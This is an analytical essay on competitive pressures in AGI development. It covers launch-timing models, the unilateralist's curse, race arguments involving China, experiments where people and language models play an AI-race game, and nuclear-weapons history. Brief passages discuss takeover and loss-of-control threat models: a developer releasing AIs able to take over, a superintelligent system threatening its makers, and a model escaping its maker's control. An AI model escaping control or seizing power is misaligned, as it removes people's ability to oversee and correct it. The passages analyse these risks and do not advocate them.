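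*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* shows how much an individual's preferred launch time can differ from humanity's. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch improves faster than the danger of waiting reduces it. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and waiting carries a yearly risk d, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to d/(d + 0.1). For humanity as a whole, d is the chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. For someone who cares only about their own survival, d is their own chance of dying. At 1% a year, roughly the risk for a 60-year-old man in a rich country, they would launch at a risk of about 9%. At 5% a year, they would launch at a risk of 33%.

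A selfish 60-year-old founder would launch at about nine times the level of risk that is best for humanity's survival, and so would any other selfish 60-year-old. Ambition has little to do with this conflict, which is between people alive today and later generations, and between the old and the young.

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader predicted that people would quote it loosely to support acceleration. Bostrom answered that counting only existing people may be one component of a more plausible view. The paper is also a poor defence of a hurried launch, because under many of its parameter settings the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A developer with rivals weeks behind may find it very hard to pause.

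### How the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Even developers who want only what is best for everyone can do harm if they disagree about a risk and any of them can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose that launching a certain system would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value independently, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and launches if its estimate is above zero. A single developer launches only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one launches 58% of the time, even though none of them is greedy or careless. Whether the system is launched depends on the highest estimate,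 which tends to rise with the number of developers.

Private motives make this worse if they bias a developer's judgement. If wishful thinking adds 0.5 to every estimate, a single developer wrongly goes ahead 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time.

One remedy is for developers to decide by majority vote. The five developers in the first example would then launch wrongly about 3% of the time, and would approve a good project, with a true value of +1, about 97% of the time. Giving each developer a veto would be a mistake, because at least one of them would block the good project 58% of the time. Where no vote is possible, each developer can require stronger evidence before launching. In the example, each would have to require an estimate above about 0.8, instead of above zero, to bring the chance that any of the five launches wrongly back down to 16%.

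The 58% assumes that developers make errors independently. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong launch would stay at 16% however many companies there were, but a vote among them would not correct the error. Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AGI for the simpler reason that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

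But optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the people building strong AI think it is very dangerous. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Alexander points out that AI leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

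People who expect a serious risk of disaster but keep building AI must have some other reason. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested three: they believe somebody else will build it anyway, they want to make a lot of money or, in some cases, they want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

### Moral ambition

A moral aim can raise G far more than money could. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns about the influence of one such aim in AI companies. It comes from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it. If AIs can be happy, they could eventually be far more numerous than people and much happier. The greatest total might then come from a universe full of AIs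 in which humans have a very small place or none.

Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but the argument requires only that some would accept a risk of it for a large enough gain. A utilitarian developer might believe that AIs would make better decisions than humans and that permanent human control would prevent most of the wellbeing the future could hold. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control, that developer could be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks calls this an "insider threat" and wants the government to be able to block it.

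The evidence that such people hold power is weaker than the argument. Hendrycks lists ties of friendship and marriage between senior staff at Anthropic and the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many utilitarian members. These ties don't show what anyone would do in a crisis. Hendrycks also cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, but this is one researcher's impression of the field, that of Andrew Critch.

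Effective altruists replied in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post that recommends the essay. One commenter objected that the movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively", and wrote that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, may suffer, or may fail to create a flourishing future. Another argued that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs must first solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anybody's wellbeing. A third thought that such an AI might still look after its own wellbeing very well. There was also a complaint that Hendrycks treats utilitarianism as wrong because it leads to a conclusion most people dislike, even though slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

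The disagreement is about the size of L in the threshold rule. If whatever replaced humanity would feel nothing, L is enormous, because extinction would destroy almost all the good the future could contain, while a delay of some decades would lose very little by comparison. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for the long-run future if they reduce the risk of extinction. For a utilitarian who is confident that AI successors would flourish, L is small, because most of the future's value would survive human extinction. The same moral theory can therefore recommend extreme caution or a reckless gamble, depending on what one believes about the inner lives of machines, which nobody can yet check.

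L can be close to zero for people who care about intelligence itself and not about wellbeing. Hendrycks quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction "would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. Hendrycks thinks this outlook is less dangerous than utilitarianism because it is rarer among the people in charge and shocks almost everyone who hears it.

As an alternative, Hendrycks recommends that people weight each being's wellbeing by how closely it is connected to them, a theory developed in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026). Critics have found awkward results in this theory too. A forum commenter noted that it gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, once enough copies of a suffering person exist, the theory counts additional copies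 as barely worse. But the flaws of Eigenism don't justify the utilitarian gamble, which people of almost any moral outlook can reject because nobody asked them whether to take it.

### "Better that I build it than someone worse"

Many developers give a more modest justification. They say that someone will build strong AI anyway, and that it had better be someone careful. This can be a good argument only under certain conditions.

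Suppose there is one rival. If the careful developer stays out, the rival builds strong AI with probability q, and its system causes a catastrophe with probability r. If the careful developer enters, it finishes first with probability w, and its own system has a risk of p. Otherwise the rival finishes first, with a risk of r′, which may differ from r because the rival now has competition. Entering lowers the overall risk if

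wp + (1 − w)r′ < qr.

The invented cases below start with a rival and a careful developer. The rival is certain to build and has a 30% risk. The careful developer has a 10% risk and an even chance of finishing first. Each later case changes only what its description mentions.

| Case | Risk if the careful developer stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Entry changes nobody's behaviour | 30% | 20% |
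| The careful developer has only a 10% chance of finishing first | 30% | 28% |
| Competition raises its own risk to 20% and the rival's to 40% | 30% | 30% |
| The rival alone had only a 60% chance of building | 18% | 20% |

The careful developer therefore needs a good chance of winning, and it must stay much safer than its rival under competitive pressure. It must also avoid making its rival faster or less careful, which is difficult because every strong new competitor attracts investment and shows the others what is possible.

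Where these conditions hold, the case for building is serious. If every cautious person refused to work on strong AI, only incautious people would build it. A company at the front can also study the most advanced systems directly, and governments are more likely to listen to it. However, a developer can slow down without leaving the field. In Gan's model, a company that does this alone still reduces the risk, though by much less than a common rule would.

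Being safer than a worse rival is also a low standard. A developer with a 20% risk of killing everyone is safer than one with a 30% risk, but few people would want either to go ahead. A careful developer also can't count on reckless rivals to fail. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* gives two examples of large companies that cut corners and stayed at the top of very competitive industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in a flight control system before two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

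Several rivals can each believe that they are the safest, although at most one can be right. Each knows its own intentions and precautions in detail but sees the others mainly through their products and their worst headlines. Suppose two developers each pose a real risk of 25%, but each believes that its own risk is 15% and the other's is 35%. Each concludes that entering the race with an even chance of winning will cut the danger from 35% to 25%. In fact neither reduces the danger, and they increase it if they hurry because of each other. Rivals can make this mistake even without vanity, because if two equally careful developers each make an unbiased, independent guess about which of them is safer, both will pick themselves a quarter of the time.

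A developer who sincerely builds strong AI only because a worse rival otherwise would should be willing to stop if its rivals stop too. Curi and colleagues describe the companies as going full speed ahead while they "practically beg for regulation or a global pause". This behavior is consistent with that willingness, but also with asking for a pause because they expect nobody to grant one.

### China as the worse rival

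The argument is most influential when the worse rival is a country. Under Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, for example, the United States would take the lead in AI and eventually negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Someone who fears that the Chinese government would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent and worldwide has a reason to race even if American systems are no safer than Chinese ones.

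Rendall and colleagues agree that superintelligence could make tyranny last, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They find that Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China won't start a war to stop the United States from building superintelligence first, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. The lead may not last, since some analysts expect spies to copy whatever the leader discovers. Talk of a race could also be self-fulfilling, because China might start to race if it believed the United States already was. In the terms used above, American haste would then have raised q, the chance that the rival builds at all.

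Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the argument for racing and try to show that they defeat it. Those premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care above all about their own survival. Three dangers follow:

- **War.** A rational rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. It would hold back if it did not understand the stakes, if it did not know about the project or if it expected to win. But the premises rule out ignorance of the stakes, a project this large would be almost impossible to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be close enough to do so.
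- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower would also threaten the country that made it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, and that is when control would be hardest to keep.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled such a system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. Racing in secret would also leave the public no say in how they got it.

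A country has to get past all three to win anything worth having. If its chance of getting past each were 80%, a generous figure, its chance of getting past all three would be only 51%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which they could resolve if they had a reliable way to verify each other's restraint.

Their argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and overwhelming military advantage. If AI progress is gradual, rivals can keep up, which reduces both the advantage of being first and the risk that a race starts a war. The argument also concerns governments that put survival first, whereas a company may want only the commercial prize, which it can win without a system that could defeat an army. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would restrain that company only if its own government enforced it.

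## Experiments and statistical studies of competition and corner-cutting

The formal models are based on the assumptions that people cut corners when a rival might beat them, and that they cut fewer when the danger is greater. Researchers can test both assumptions by studying how people behave, but only with stakes far smaller than those of strong AI. They have had volunteers race for small sums of money, watched AI experts play developers, and measured the work of scientists racing to publish before their rivals.

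### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned a model of the AI race into a game for volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid a little more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

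Unsafe choices could hurt a player only at the end of the race, when the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no setback and kept the small sums they had earned along the way.

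The expected earnings in this table are calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last column covers the 338 people in the main analysis, from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Units each if both always choose Safe | Units each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of people's choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
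| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a pair of reckless players could expect to earn about an eighth as much as a careful pair, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. However, a player who always chose Safe against someone who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 5 units.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han wrote down two predictions, neither of which held. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how that person would play.

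The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not playing as their model had predicted. Its members chose Unsafe more often, but the comparison is unreliable because this group played in a later wave and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of those who faced a maximum risk of 60%. In an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

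The result on taste for risk is weak evidence about AI companies, because it comes from choices between gambles worth at most £1.40. If it did carry over, it would count against blaming the race on reckless personalities, but not necessarily against blaming it on ambition, since a person can be extremely ambitious without enjoying gambles at all.

### Copying a rival

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Such searches can suggest ideas to test, but they also turn up coincidences, so their results are less trustworthy than a confirmed prediction.

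The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe just after their rival had. The coefficient is about 0.6, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. The evidence is weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There the coefficient falls to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057, meaning a pattern at least this strong would appear about 5.7% of the time if there were no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

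The pattern in the paper's title, that players who were behind took more risks and players who were ahead took fewer, has less support. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe (p = 0.048). But the p-value rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round, and in a simpler version players in the lead appeared slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect is hard to measure partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in the lead are more likely to be habitual risk-takers. This can hide any caution that comes from being ahead.

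Even the apparent imitation may not be a response to the rival's choices, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, and the researchers did not control what the rival did. A cleaner test would pit people against a programmed opponent that switched to Unsafe at random moments.

The larger problem is that the experiment tests neither of the two ideas at the centre of the worry about AI companies: that competition makes people more reckless, and that they will accept harm to others in order to win. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people took more risks than they would have taken alone. A solitary player with the same payoffs might have chosen Unsafe just as often, simply because it paid more. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

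### The same race with language models as players

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with AI language models in place of people. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played the race many times. Over the first five rounds they differed from one another far more than from chance variation:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
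|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it played differently. The rival's last choice was by far the most useful predictor of a person's next move, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. People's play was also much more varied. A program that sorted the races by their course found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two.

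Opus 5 reacted to the danger much more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate of 33% implies that it rarely chose Unsafe at the middle level either. Theory also predicts an abrupt switch, but at a higher risk. In a simplified version of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population, players should choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's rates barely changed, at 64%, 56% and 56%. Several of the formal models described earlier predict that selfish developers stop racing once the danger passes some threshold, but the human players showed no sign of one within the range of risks tested.

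Pham and colleagues described each imaginary company's boss to the models in the prompt, using six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk had made no visible difference. The models may simply have been doing what the description implied, so this result should not be read as evidence about bold founders.

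It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers quizzed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. In another test, replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q could change how it played, depending on which letter stood for which word.

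The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors mean less safety. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither result supports a steady rise in unsafe choices, but the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so the results are only weak evidence against that prediction. Language models are cheap to test and useful for finding faults in a game's design, but they are a poor substitute for the people who run AI companies.

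### Experts in the role of developers

Role-playing games let players negotiate, spy, make treaties and lie, rather than only choose between two options as in laboratory games, but they provide much weaker evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, the teams divide their research effort between making AI more capable and making it safe, and take up to two other actions, which they can keep secret.

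A typical session had 8 to 12 players, many of whom knew the subject well. In at least 10 sessions, most players worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, most were training for such work. In four sessions, the players were staff of AI companies. Five more sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk more than most people.

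The players usually raced anyway. Company teams spent much of their time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then put most of their own research into capabilities and left safety until the end. Teams stole one another's research in almost every session. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI on the last turn, and each then rolled dice to find out whether its system was safe. In quite a few sessions the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, and in a few the players used nuclear weapons. Teams agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly in only a few sessions, and when the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, at least one usually cheated.

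In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

The game's design made this result likely. The game has set conditions for victory and ends after a few hours, so a team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance of winning and never sees the safer world that its patience might have brought. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, though they later found their timetable surprisingly accurate. Some teams paused development before the most advanced level, and the facilitators recall that these sessions often ended well. Almost every session had at least one team that championed safety, though sometimes only from midway through the game.

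The record of the sessions is also thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied on the facilitators' memories for much of the rest. The facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They give few counts, so words like "often" and "usually" reflect their impressions. They also left out sessions of a newer version that offers players a menu of policies for governing AI. Those sessions might have gone differently.

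The sessions add an example of racing without greed. Nobody stood to become rich, and many of the players had chosen careers in reducing the same risks that they took for their teams in the game. When they played companies racing against a rival, they behaved much as critics say that AI companies do. This fits the view that the position matters more than the person who holds it, but the support is weak because people playing a game expect to try to win, and the deaths in it are imaginary.

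### Does competition make people behave worse?

Philosophers and economists have argued for centuries about how competition affects moral behaviour. Adam Smith thought that markets would civilise people, and Karl Marx expected the opposite. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tried to settle the question by experiment. It had two features that the race game lacked: it compared people who were competing with people who were not, and nearly all of its tasks let people gain at someone else's expense.

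Earlier experiments on this question had given different answers, so the researchers asked teams around the world to design their own. They drew 50 of the 95 designs at random, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. In January 2022 they ran all 45 online at the same time with 18,123 people, about 400 for each design. They randomly assigned each person to an experiment and to either compete or not. The combined analysis included every result, so no one could leave out a disappointing one.

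In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer. Those competing also got 70p if they reported a higher score than a stranger. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, the best of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and afterwards everyone decided how much of 50p to give to charity. A third team awarded medals with no cash value, then let people pay a small sum to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

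Competition made people behave slightly worse on average, by 0.086 of a standard deviation. If the people who were not competing were ranked from worst-behaved to best, the average competitor would place about 47th out of 100 instead of 50th. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.14, so the effect is probably real, but even the top of that range is small by the usual standards of psychology.

The effect of competition also varies widely between designs. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimate this variation at 0.17 of a standard deviation, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave better in about three in ten designs. Anyone who cites a single experiment as proof that competition corrupts, or that it doesn't, is therefore relying heavily on that experiment's design.

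Two checks make the average effect look even weaker. The teams rated one another's designs for quality before the data came in, and the better-rated half show no clear effect, although a small effect is also harder to detect with half the designs. In four designs, the competing and non-competing groups had different dropout rates, which can distort a comparison. The estimated effect for the other 41 is 0.066.

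The designs most relevant to AI are those in which bad behaviour helps a person to win, as skipping safety tests might help a developer. Of the 45 designs, 26 were of this kind, including the puzzle contest. The researchers found no sign that competition did more harm in these designs than in the others, but they warn that they had too few designs to detect a moderate difference.

The participants in these experiments were strangers who competed online for a few minutes and a few pounds. In that setting, the results give little support to the idea that competition turns decent people into bad ones. Competition between AI companies can still be dangerous, because even a small change in average behaviour matters when one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster. The results suggest looking for larger effects where people compete for something they care about.

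### Scientists who fear being scooped

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Scientists still compete for credit, which brings them jobs, grants and prizes, and they commonly lose races to publish, which is known as being scooped. Their desire for fame, advancement and victory over rivals resembles some of the motives that critics see in AI founders.

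*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, where, unlike in most fields, it is possible to measure whether hurried discoveries are worse. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One score is resolution, the fineness of detail the data can show, which researchers cannot fake. The database also records when each team was working on which protein, so Hill and Stein could identify races even between teams that may not have known about each other.

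Hill and Stein first estimated how much attention each protein was likely to bring to whoever solved it, using only facts that scientists could have known in advance, such as which organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th):

- Promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race, a rise of 4 percentage points.
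- Teams finished them more than two months faster.
- The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality.

The last of these differences is large, and it means that the proteins scientists most wanted to understand got the sloppiest work. If quality followed a bell curve, the typical structure of a promising protein would be better than only about 24% of the structures of unpromising ones.

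Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins are simply harder to map. Accounting for size and complexity hardly changed their result. They also had a better test, because some of the structures came from structural genomics groups, which the American government funds to map a wide variety of proteins for others to use. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If promising proteins had worse structures only because they were harder to map, quality should decline just as much in these groups' work. It declined less, which points to racing as a cause.

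The comparison is imperfect because scientists were not randomly assigned to structural genomics groups, which may differ from university laboratories in their methods as well as their motives. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences and randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive chose faster work and fewer quality checks. The survey recorded only what researchers said they would do, but their answers agree with the database evidence on what other scientists did.

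The rewards that produce this behaviour are modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), teams that lost a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, so they still got most of the credit. If scientists rush to avoid a loss of that size, developers who expect the loser to get almost nothing have a much stronger reason to rush.

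Other teams usually solved the important proteins again, which recovered most of the lost quality. Redoing an experiment costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since the database opened in 1971. That estimate excludes any benefit from having the rougher first versions sooner. People who fear a loss of control over strong AI think its developers might not get a second chance to fix rushed work.

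### Who pays for the cut corner

Competition does not degrade every kind of quality. Much seems to depend on whether the customer suffers when a company cuts a corner.

In vehicle emissions testing, corner-cutting can benefit the customer. Drivers want their cars to pass and choose the garage, while other people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American test stations in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, so a station that protected the public by testing strictly risked losing business.

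Airlines are different because a crash kills their own passengers and crew and frightens away future customers. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling in the decades after the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978, although critics had feared that low-fare competitors would skimp on maintenance. Competition may still have done harm, because aircraft were improving all over the world and accidents might have fallen even faster without it. The government also kept its safety rules when it deregulated fares.

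AI companies face both kinds of incentive. A model that deletes a customer's files or invents a legal case loses its maker business, so competition should help fix such faults. But the harm from a model that helps someone make a weapon, or that escapes its maker's control, falls mostly on people who aren't the company's customers. A company's good record on everyday reliability is therefore weak evidence of how it handles catastrophic risks.

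### Why the effects differ so much

The measured effects of competition range from 0.09 of a standard deviation among volunteers to 0.7 among structural biologists, partly because the studies differ in design.

| Study | Comparison with less competition | Who bears the harm | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | None | The player | A £2 prize |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | None | Imaginary people | Winning a game |
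| Huber and colleagues | Yes, assigned at random | Other players, charities or the experimenters | Pence to a few pounds |
| Hill and Stein | Groups with less reason to race | Scientists who rely on the work | Careers |

The two numbers measure different things. Huber and colleagues' 0.09 is the difference between competing and not competing. Hill and Stein's 0.7 is the difference between very promising and unpromising proteins, and some of it may have causes other than racing. Publishing a blurry protein structure is also not a moral failing. A scientist who publishes early may believe the work is good enough and the field is better off having it now. Many AI developers say the same about their models.

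The studies give stronger evidence that rivalry makes people rush than that it makes them stop caring about others. If ordinary, conscientious people rush whenever someone else might get the credit, changing what the winner gets would do more good than replacing the people in charge. The structural genomics groups are an encouraging example, since they worked in the same field under different rewards and did more careful work on important proteins.

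None of these designs accounts for selection. Huber and colleagues' experiments assigned people to compete at random, whereas the founders of AI companies chose to enter the race and investors chose which of them to fund. Both choices may favour people who are unusually keen to win or unusually sure of their own judgement. An average over thousands of volunteers could badly underestimate how readily such people cut corners.

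## Earlier dual-use races: nuclear weapons and biology

Physicists and biologists have already raced to build technologies that could harm millions of people, and many of them left letters, minutes or testimony about their reasons. No experiment can have stakes as large as those of strong AI, but these races came closer.

### The atomic bomb after Germany fell behind

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear that Hitler would get one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. This assumption was cautious, but it also suited Compton, who wanted a bigger and faster American programme. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know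 there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that the Germans were deciding at about the same time that a bomb would take too much effort. Germany was therefore not trying to build one for most of the war.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this while any evidence pointed the other way. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, years later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no bomb, in a passage quoted in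 the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time, according to Wellerstein, even Goudsmit wanted further proof, and Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945.

Because the German threat faded gradually, nobody had to decide on a particular day whether to keep building the bomb without it. Meanwhile, the bomb's purpose changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

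Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the one scientist who left the project. He had joined to deter Hitler, but heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* describes what he learned about why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were all part of a conscientious minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

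Rotblat wrote his account forty years later, and the head of intelligence at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so it is far from a survey of his colleagues. But nobody in it stayed to get rich. By his account, curiosity, career and a public motive new to the project, ending the war, were enough to keep people working.

The public knew nothing about the bomb and had no say in its risks. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, said there had never been any real chance of it. If Compton remembered correctly, a few officials and scientists had chosen a limit on humanity's behalf. The 10% risk that many AI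 researchers now attach to AI is about 30,000 times that limit.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon. The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in a form of hydrogen called deuterium. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the advisory group.

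The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb project a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present supported it. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so the bomb's power had no natural limit. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

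The majority also thought that coming second would be tolerable if the Russians built the bomb anyway, as some said they might. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians ever used such a bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

The Commission itself split three to two against building the bomb at that time, according to its chairman's memorandum to President Truman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Gordon Dean, in the minority, objected that renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly, and wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first. Henry Smyth, in the majority, argued that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. The memorandum reported that several scientists had become "missionaries for the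 project" and that members of Congress had returned from the laboratories full of enthusiasm.

The enthusiasts won. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, recommended building the bomb. The Secretary of Defense sent their advice to Truman without showing it to the other two members of the committee Truman had set up to consider the question. When all three met Truman on 31 January 1950, he had already made up his mind. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to a blog article from Oxford University Press.

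In a public statement reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Truman said he had told the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". His letter to Lilienthal, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and told officials to release nothing more about it without his approval. The advisers had wanted the government to declassify enough for the public to understand what the weapon would do.

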